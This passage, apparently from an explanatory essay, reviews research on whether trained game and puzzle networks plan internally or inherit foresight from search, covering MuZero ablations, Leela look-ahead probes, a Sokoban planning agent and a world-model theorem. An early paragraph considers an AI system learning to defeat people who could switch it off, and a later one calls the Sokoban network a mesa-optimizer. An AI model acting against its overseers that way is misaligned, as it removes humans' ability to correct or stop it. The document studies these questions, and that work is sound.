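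However, a training process that doesn't involve prediction can still produce something that predicts. Natural selection produced people, who predict the consequences of their actions, and something similar may happen in trained networks. Straka and colleagues found a component of the Generals.io network that seemed to track the enemy's hidden base. After the armies had met but before the base came into view, this component focused on the correct block of the map on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing among 64 blocks. This is an estimate of the game's present state, not a future one, and the team did not establish that the network uses it to choose moves. An agent that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without a model provides more direct evidence of internal planning.

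Learning from real consequences requires the learner to fail, usually many times, and be able to continue afterwards. The robot could fall over repeatedly, and a population of bacteria can survive enormous losses. But a machine learning this way to defeat people who could switch it off would get few attempts, and each failure would warn them. It would have to predict what would work or practise somewhere safer, such as in a sufficiently accurate simulator. The sceptic's premise is therefore most plausible for harmful acts that a system cannot rehearse.

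## How much of the skill comes from search during training

If a search-free player owes its skill to search during training, training it without that search should produce a much weaker player. Researchers have run several versions of this experiment, and the results depend on the game and on what replaces the search.

### Three uses of search in MuZero

The most direct test is in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), which examined the parts of MuZero, the DeepMind program that searches with a learned model. MuZero uses tree search in three ways. During training, the search picks the program's moves, which determine the situations the network learns from. The search results also become the targets that the network learns to match. After training, the search picks the moves when the program is tested.

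The team tested versions of the program with search turned on or off for these jobs. Without search to choose its moves, a version picked them from the network's preferences. Without search to compute its targets, a version looked only one step ahead with the learned model. The scores below are medians across eight tasks, scaled so that an untrained network scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

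| Search sets the targets | Search picks training moves | Search picks test moves | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No, one step only | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No, one step only | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

The first four versions all play without search, so the differences between them come from training. Using search for both training jobs nearly doubles the score, from 46.7 to 90.3, which is good evidence for the objection. But the version whose training looks only one step ahead still gets almost half of the full program's score, which is evidence against a strong form of the objection. Even that version uses a model, so it isn't an example of training without prediction.

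In the third version, search only leads the network into more useful situations during training, and the network never learns to match the conclusions of a deep search. Those situations helped about as much as learning from the conclusions, which complicates the claim that the network inherits the results of search.

The median hides large differences between tasks. The next table covers the three versions that searched during training but not in the test.

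| Task | Targets only | Training moves only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot (swing a jointed pendulum upright) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (make a simulated animal run) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (make a simulated figure stand) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari game set in a mine) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari maze game) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (simplified maze game) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
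| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |

Sokoban and Go are the two tasks people most associate with thinking ahead, and in both the network gained more from search targets than from experience chosen by search. In Sokoban, where a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, good experience did not help without search targets. The objection is therefore strongest for the kind of game that started the dispute.

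Searching during the test made little difference in most tasks, but it made a large difference in Acrobot and Go. The full program won 72% of its Go games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard, while the version that had searched only during training won 40%. So in Go, search during training provided a good part of the program's skill, but search during play still added a good deal.

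### Shallow trees and unfamiliar mazes

Hamrick and colleagues also varied how many steps deep the training search could go, while keeping the amount of search the same. Depth hardly mattered in most tasks. Searching only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper search did better in both. In Minipacman, deeper search made the player worse.

This doesn't mean that two steps of foresight are enough to play Go. A shallow search ends in the network's stored values, which earlier shallow searches have already improved. Foresight can build up over many rounds, as it did in Samuel's checkers program. An objector can therefore accept that no single search went many moves ahead and still hold that all of them together did.

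The experiments on new mazes help show whether search lets a player adapt to unfamiliar situations where stored answers alone would fail. The team trained Minipacman players on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them on others, including a hand-made maze in a different style. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which performance fell sharply. Searching with an exact simulator helped more, especially for players that had seen few mazes. But even with the exact simulator, performance levelled off far below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved.

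Search did so little because it relied on what the network had learned, which did not fit the new mazes either. Another test showed how heavily search relies on the network. When the team replaced MuZero's search with one that tries every move in turn and ignores the network's preferences, performance collapsed, even with an exact simulator. In Sokoban, trying all five actions and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the network's preferences. The network's values were probably least accurate for moves it would rarely make, and this search tried those moves as often as any others.

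### Newer experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole MuZero study since 2025, but two newer experiments test parts of it. *When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added a rule-based helper to an AlphaZero-style search. The helper spots urgent moves, such as blocking an opponent about to complete five in a row in Gomoku or rescuing stones about to be captured in Go. It steers the search towards those moves, and the network can learn about them only through the search results and the games that follow. The team could turn the helper on or off separately for training and testing.

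The table gives the share of forced defences that each network found.

| Game | Trained without helper, tested without | Trained with helper, tested without | Trained with helper, tested with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gomoku (9×9) | 13.8% | 26.3% | 100% |
| Go (19×19) | 0.6% | 33.8% | 99.6% |

Between the first and last columns, the gain was about 86 percentage points in Gomoku and 99 in Go, but only about 13 and 33 points remained once the helper was gone. A study that compared only those two columns might overstate how well the networks had learned to defend. The remaining gain was also narrow. One network trained with the helper led its counterpart trained without it by 17.3 points on Gomoku patterns like those in training, but by only 1.3 points on patterns of a new shape.

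This supports the objection, because guidance that entered only through search did end up in the weights. It also supports the view that stored answers don't generalize far beyond training. But the networks were very weak, since each Go network trained on only about 1,300 practice games, and every test still ran a small search of 32 simulations. The experiment measures only what networks learn from a helper inside the search, rather than from search as a whole.

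The other experiment removed tree search from training altogether. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained networks to estimate the value of a position from the positions one move later:

target(s) = max_a [R(s, a) − γV(s′)]

Here R is the reward for move a, s′ is the position that move leads to, and V is the network's current estimate for that position. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, so a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player.

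Each target depends only on positions one move ahead, but every round of training carries information back one more move. If a table stored a value for every position, all the values would be correct after at most h rounds in a game of at most h moves. A neural network only approximates such a table, and researchers had reason to fear that its errors would compound. This did not happen in any of the 20 training runs on each of two games, Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board.

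Both games are small enough for a program to solve exactly, so the team could measure how wrong each network was. The networks trained without tree search estimated values more accurately than AlphaZero-style networks, even those trained with 512 simulations per move. They also played well against an AlphaZero-style opponent that ran 512 simulations before each move, scoring −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game). In these matches, the networks trained without search looked only one move ahead, which takes at most seven evaluations in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

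In the larger games, Othello and 9×9 Go, the new networks lost more often than they won against MiniZero, an AlphaZero-style program running 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero got stronger when Boige and colleagues used the networks' value estimates in its search. They suggest that search may matter more for choosing moves than for learning good values, which is nearly the reverse of the conclusion from MuZero.

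The two studies may disagree because their simple versions differ. MuZero's one-step version had to learn its model and played from preferences without looking ahead. The newer networks used the exact rules of the game and looked one move ahead when they played. Neither study tested full-size Go or chess.

The newer result matters to the objection because it means a program can become strong at a small game without learning from a deep search. Training still involves prediction, since the program works out where every legal move would lead before it updates a value. By the textbook definition, this is planning in very small steps.

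### The same network with and without search

Chess shows more clearly what search adds during play, because the same trained network can be run with or without it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* compares three versions each of Leela and AlphaZero, whose networks both learned from tree search. One version followed the network's move preferences, another used its value estimates to compare the positions one move ahead, and the third ran a full search of 400 simulations.

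| Program and measure | Preferences only | Values, one move ahead | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela, Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |

Without search, Leela's rating falls by 566 Elo points and AlphaZero's by 693. By the usual Elo formula, Leela playing from its move preferences alone would be expected to score about four points in 100 games against Leela with search, and AlphaZero about two against AlphaZero with search. Looking one move ahead recovers 126 of Leela's lost Elo points and 215 of AlphaZero's.

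These gaps are evidence against the idea that training with search lets a network play equally well without it. They don't measure how much search contributed during training, because the comparison doesn't include a version of Leela or AlphaZero trained without search. A network that plays at 2292 might owe that level to search during training, or it might have reached about the same level without it.

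Leela looking one move ahead, however, is only 52 points behind AlphaZero with its full search. The programs differ in design, training and age, and DeepMind's team warns against reading much into comparisons between engines. Still, a better-trained network can evidently make up for much less search.

### An exchange rate between training and play

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) estimated how much training it takes to replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, then tested some of the 9×9 players with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes, where a node is a position that the search examines.

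For players of equal strength, ten times as much computation in training replaced about fifteen times as much at play. In logarithms:

log₁₀(reduction at play) ≈ 1.18 × log₁₀(increase in training)

Suppose a player searches 64 nodes before each move, and its developers want it to play equally well with a single node, which amounts to no search. This cuts computation during play by a factor of 64, and log₁₀ 64 is about 1.81. Dividing by 1.18 gives 1.53, and 10^1.53 is about 34, so the developers would need about 34 times as much computation for training.

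A 34-fold increase in training computation is large for a single game but small when spread over billions of moves. Using it to replace search also sacrifices strength. Jones found that ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points until players approached perfect play, so a player that kept its search would have gained roughly 770 points from the same increase.

Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less computation at play than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests an explanation: a search at play has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions that might arise.

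The exchange rate shows that computation done beforehand can replace search during play, but it doesn't show that the earlier computation has to be search. All these networks trained with a 64-node search before every practice move, so more training usually meant more search as well as larger networks and more updates. The figures don't separate these factors. The exchange rate therefore supports the objection less strongly than it would if it measured only the effect of moving foresight from play into training.

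The rate comes from a single game, so it may not hold for chess. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), playing strength also rises predictably with training computation in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. That result covers only training, not the rate at which training replaces search.

### A model that outplays the people it copied

All the players so far learned with help from a program that worked out where moves lead, using either the rules or a learned model. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models without such help. Their models learned by predicting the next character in written records of games between people on Lichess. The training data included no images of the board, no rules and no engine scores for the moves.

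The team trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. It then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish. The first two models reached about 1500, well above every player they had learned from, but the third did not surpass the players in its training games.

The explanation is a kind of vote. A model trained to predict moves by many players learns their average:

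f̄(move | position) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(move | position)

Here k is the number of players and fᵢ gives the probability that player i makes a certain move. A model that picks moves in proportion to these probabilities makes the players' mistakes as often as they do. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, such a model can't beat the best player. But developers can lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most probable move. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the move with the most support among the players.

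In an invented example, a position has five plausible moves. Each player picks the best move 40% of the time and each of the other four 15% of the time. A model trained on these players' games and sampled at low temperature plays the most common move, so it picks the best move every time and does better in such positions than any player it learned from.

The vote can also combine different strengths. Suppose one player always finds the best of five moves in endgames but guesses at random in openings, and another does the reverse. In either phase, their average gives the best move (100% + 20%)/2 = 60% and each of the others 10%. The model therefore picks the best move in both phases, while each player reliably finds it in only one.

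The experiments fit this account. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on the weakest players raised how often it chose Stockfish's top move from 22.6% to 29.6%. The gains were concentrated in a small number of positions, as one would expect if the model was mainly avoiding blunders that different players make in different places. Players' moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose, which may be why the third model did not improve on its sources.

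Whether this is skill without foresight depends on whether the players looked ahead. People rated 1000 do, though not very far or reliably. They notice that a piece can be captured, or that a move threatens checkmate. Their moves reflect some of what they foresee, so the model's training certainly drew on human predictions, and an objector can reasonably say that the model inherited them.

It is harder to attribute the model's better play to anyone's foresight. The added strength came from averaging players' choices, which involves no looking ahead. The players need not have looked ahead either. The mathematics requires only that the best move get more support than any other, whether people found it by calculation, by habit or by copying a stronger friend. We can't tell from the game records which of these the players used, so the experiment can't show how much of the skill began as prediction.

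Voting can also discard good moves that only a few players look far enough ahead to find. If one player in ten sees that a sacrifice wins and the rest prefer a safe capture, a model at low temperature will always capture. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and they say it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. A model trained this way can be more reliable than any of the players it learned from, but it has no way to detect that the one player who looked further ahead was right.

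## Whether trained networks look ahead internally

The evidence so far concerns how developers trained search-free players and how well those players perform. It can't settle whether a network works out future moves internally. If it does, the network makes some predictions of its own each time it moves, rather than relying only on the conclusions of predictions made during training.

Such a player couldn't refute the sceptic's premise, but it would show that a network can learn to predict without a built-in environment model. The lack of a visible planner would then not be evidence that an AI system can't plan.

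Researchers use "planning" to mean different things. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and reserves "search" for generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. A network could therefore have a plan and act on it without searching. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

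### Three tests on a Leela network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of future moves inside a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each layer has a list of numbers, called activations, for every square of the board. The network scores a move using only the final activations of the squares where the move starts and ends. The team guessed that the network might also store information about later moves in the activations of the squares where the pieces would land.

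The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a best line of at least three moves, counting both sides' moves. They discarded puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve, since those might not need look-ahead, and puzzles that the main network got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to take it with a pawn. The sacrifice makes sense only because White's rook can then give checkmate on h4.

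The first test, activation patching, shows which squares hold information the network needs. The team made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They ran the main network on both boards, then copied one square's activations in one layer from the altered run into the original run. They measured the effect on the correct move in log odds:

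log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

When the team replaced the layer 10 activations on the square where the third move would land, the log odds that the network gave to the first move fell by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations on the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would take 50% to 37%. This comparison excludes the first move's landing square, which one would expect to matter.

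The team also disabled attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much each square receives from every other. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

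Other heads connect squares the way a particular piece moves. Of the 360 heads, the team found 22 that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about what the piece could do after it lands, which is close to predicting a consequence.

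For the last test, the team trained a probe, a small formula that reads a fact from a network's activations:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here t₁ and t₃ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, and h_y is the list of activations on square y. Training the probe sets the matrices U and V and the constant c, and softmax turns the scores for the 64 squares into probabilities. The probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights, so the information came mostly from what the network had learned.

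The patching test found no similar role for the square of the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. But anticipating replies is a large part of looking ahead in chess, so the evidence is incomplete.

### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied these methods to longer lines of moves in the same network. The network held some information about moves as late as the seventh in a line, which is the player's fourth turn. A probe was less accurate for moves further ahead, and its accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a random network.

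The look-ahead also depended on the kind of puzzle. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. L12H12 was also more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head was more active in lines that did not. It is not obvious why a general search procedure would treat these cases so differently. But L12H12 responded to the same pattern of landing squares whether it came early or late in a line, so it isn't tied to a fixed number of moves ahead.

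Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two first moves, each with its own continuation. Disrupting the third move's landing square in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other line. This is the best evidence from chess that the network weighs the continuations of more than one move.

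*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* splits BT4's activations into features, many with a recognisable meaning, such as a square that an enemy rook defends, and traces which features influenced each move. On average, BT4's top two moves shared only about 7% of their most influential features, and only 1.6% when it strongly preferred one move. BT4 thus seems to assess rival moves largely separately and at the same time.

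Yet in one position BT4 gave White's immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, ranking it below a pawn capture at 35.8%. When the researchers removed a white pawn that played no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defence. Assessing moves side by side therefore differs from checking where they lead, since a program that used the rules to check each legal move would have found the mate at once.

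### Correct moves that the network discards

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They read out its choice of move at each layer, with the contributions of all later layers switched off, to find puzzles in which it drops a correct move. They kept 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have found the rest of the winning line after the correct first move.

They repeated the three tests on these puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Setting the key weight in L12H12 to zero again cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The look-ahead was therefore working normally, and something else overrode its result. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last processing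 step of the final layer.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. The later layers also gave more weight to safe play, such as protecting the player's own king. To test whether this caused the errors, the team changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. Changes in random directions helped much less.

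This complicates the claim that the network plays well because it looks ahead. Look-ahead makes the correct move more likely in the tested puzzles, but the network can compute the right continuation and still play a different move. Many of these errors arise in the final layer, which also adds almost 600 Elo points to the network's overall strength. The final layer must therefore improve play in many other positions, even though it discards some winning sacrifices.

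The result also shows that a network can compute more than its moves reveal. The correct line ended in checkmate in 45.6% of these puzzles, and anyone watching the game would have concluded that the network had missed it. When the team ran the network on the positions after the correct move and after its chosen move, its forecasts also favored the correct move in 97.0% of cases.

### A puzzle solver without a search teacher

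Since Leela's networks learned from tree search, an objector can say that they only copied its look-ahead. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied had no tree search to learn from. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back. Each level is an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

The agent learned by trial and error over 250 million steps. In the standard version of this training, the agent is rewarded for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and penalized slightly for each step. Training included forecasting future reward, but the agent had no separate model of the environment.

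Bush and colleagues report that agents of the type they studied outperform MuZero at Sokoban. The network's design may therefore matter as much as training on the results of search, which the MuZero experiments seemed to show was necessary for the game. The network Bush and colleagues studied has three layers, each of which runs three times before every move and keeps 32 numbers in memory for each square. The repeated runs give the network time to work on a plan, and the memory is a convenient place to store it.

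The team looked for plans by asking two questions about each square. From which direction will the agent next step onto it? In which direction will the agent next push a box off it? The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. A probe gave each answer k a score:

l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers stored for that square, and w_k is the list of weights the probe learned for that answer. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Across the whole board, their answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though a step was sometimes missing.

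As the network ran, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked direct route with a longer one. When the team made the agent wait for five turns, which gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation, the plans became better predictions of its later actions.

To find out whether the agent used these plans, the team changed them. They added w_k to a square's stored numbers, which always raises the probe's score for answer k:

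w_k · (g + w_k) = w_k · g + ‖w_k‖²

They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then marked squares on the short route as "never" and added a direction leading onto the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The team ran 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and 200 in which a box did. The table compares these changes with random ones of similar size.

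| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the stored routes guide the agent. The routes also appeared at about the same point in training that the agent became able to benefit from extra thinking time. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mainly examples of the agent replacing a bad route.

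A later experiment partly confirms these findings. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans, without showing them the original paper. On average, the research agents recovered 75.8% of that paper's findings. They did best on the probe results and failed to discover that the Sokoban agent plans both forward and backward. The confirmation isn't fully independent, because Chung worked on both studies and the research agents knew from the question what to look for.

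### How the Sokoban network builds a route

In a similar Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could predict the directions of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before it pushes a box. Its plan changes 60% faster during these walks than at other times, so the circling seems to give the network more time to calculate.

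Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the network's weights to find out how it builds the plan. Much of the network's memory consists of grids that each stand for movement in one direction. A high value on a square means a box or the agent will move in that direction from there. For a box with a target some distance to its right, the process works roughly as follows.

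1. The network marks "push right" near the box and near the target.
2. Each time it runs, some weights extend the route forward from the box while others extend it backward from the target. Weaker connections let a route turn a corner.
3. If a route runs into a wall, the network puts negative values there. The same weights spread them back along the route and erase it, which lets another route develop.
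4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The team tested this account by erasing the values these grids carried over from one step to the next. The network's solve rate dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other grids. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the team removed the connections that make routes suppress each other. The team found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

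These weights contain part of an environment model, since they record where a push moves a box and that a wall blocks it. They are not a world model in LeCun's sense, because the team didn't find the network producing a complete next state of the board. The network still predicts some consequences of its actions when it chooses a move, although nobody built a model into it or trained it on the results of a search.

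It is less clear whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that it does not, because they found no sign that it assigned a value to each plan. The later study found that routes compete, and argued that their strengths work somewhat like action-values. But a route's strength doesn't reflect its length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network does choose between plans, but partly by which one it completes first, so it tends to take shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

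Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimizer that arises through training. It meets that definition only if this competition between routes counts as search for a plan that scores well. In either case, the objector can't trace the agent's foresight to an earlier search that compared lines of play. Training produced the ability to plan, but the agent works out its route when it sees the level.

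### Selected puzzles, unused information and general search

The chess evidence comes from a small and unusual set of positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of their original puzzles, and their selection favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the first two moves landed on the same square, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker when the squares differed. Nobody therefore knows how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary play, though the claim that the network sometimes looks ahead still stands. The team notes that DeepMind's search-free network has a similar design and strength, so it may look ahead too, but did not examine it.

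One critic tested a Leela network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. It solved long forced mates more often than short ones, although a player who worked through the moves should find long mates harder. Its forecast of winning was only about 40% when it had chosen the first move of a forced mate, and about 30% when it had missed one. The critic concluded that the network mostly recognises patterns that span several moves.

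One of the look-ahead paper's authors replied that these problems may be too hard for a fair test, because the network could often pick the right first move without identifying why it works, but agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of the network's strength. Cruz also accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Another objection is that a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and the 2024 Sokoban study shows that this happens. The team scored how well each probe predicted the future, with 100 as a perfect score, and measured how often changing the information the probe read changed the agent's action as intended.

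| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Actions changed, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of each box push | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

All four probes found information about the future, but only the one for box pushes had a large effect on behaviour. The later study suggests that a probe also picks up activity that accompanies the plan, so changing what the probe reads may miss the activity that drives behaviour. When the team instead changed the grids that store the plan, the agent acted as intended in 88.1% of cases. Written reasoning can also contain information about the future that has little effect on behaviour. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that deleting the parts of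 language models' reasoning that looked further ahead hardly changed the moves they chose.

This objection has less force against the main results for Leela and the Sokoban agent, because both teams also changed the networks' calculations and observed the effect. But those changes show only that a network uses information about particular future moves. A general search procedure should also work in new circumstances, and there is some evidence that the Sokoban agent's does. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent planning in levels with extra boxes and targets, and adjusting its plan when walls appear or disappear. It had trained only on small boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend its routes by 1.4.

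The goal was still to get boxes onto targets after all these changes. The agent can work out a new route to the goal it learned, but these experiments don't show that it could use its knowledge of how boxes move to pursue a different goal.

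## Whether general competence forces a predictive model into the policy

The Sokoban agent and a chess network each have only one goal. A system that could pursue many goals in the same environment, including some it had never practised, would seem to need some knowledge of what its actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this idea. If a policy does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The proof doesn't assume anything about how the policy was produced, so it applies whether developers used tree search, self-play or records of human behaviour.

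These probabilities make up a world model in LeCun's sense, so the theorem is relevant to whether a system's weights contain usable information about what leads to what.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always knows which state it is in, the chances of each result never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

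The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A chess network takes only the state of the game, so it can't be given any goal other than winning.

Goals consist of steps, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action there. The goal depth, n, is the number of steps the agent must complete in sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to pick the alternative more likely to succeed.

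The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The required rate is lower for hard goals, since the best possible agent would often fail at them too. The theorem requires the agent to meet this rate for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small share of those goals.

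### How accurate the recovered model is

Let P be the true chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be the observer's estimate. For any n above 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is 0.5, the agent handles goals of depth 101, and its failure rate is 0.1. The numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The table gives three other cases.

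| True probability (P) | Goal depth (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 181 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

In the second case, the estimate could fall anywhere from 0.18 to 0.82, so the observer learns very little from it. The third agent is as unreliable as the second but handles much longer goals, and the observer can learn as much from its choices as from the first agent's. For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer.

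In the last case, the possible error is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's requirement while treating a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited competence need to learn only the more common transitions. So even a very capable agent may have no model of the rare consequences of its actions, and that gap could matter a great deal in an accident.

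### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

Suppose an observer wants to know the chance that a robot's jump from one ledge lands on the next. The observer gives the robot the goal of either raising a red flag and then landing at most k of ten jumps, or raising a blue flag and then landing more than k of ten. After each jump, the robot returns to the first ledge. It can't affect how often it lands, so it should raise the flag for the more likely result.

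If the true chance of landing is 0.3, the choices are as follows.

| k | At most k landings (red) | More than k landings (blue) | Best possible agent | Agent with δ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue | Either |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red | Either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red | Red |

The best possible agent switches from blue to red at k = 3, so the observer estimates that the chance of landing is 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely result if that result is at least half as likely as the other. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

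Each jump adds two steps to the goal, one for getting to the ledge to jump and one for landing or missing. The flag adds one more, so ten jumps make a goal of depth 21, and a depth of 101 allows 50 jumps. The observer recovers the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and result. This requires only the policy's first action for each goal, not its weights, whereas the probes in the chess and Sokoban studies read a network's activations.

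Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement, but the procedure still worked well on average.

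However, the team had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

### One step, one goal and many goals

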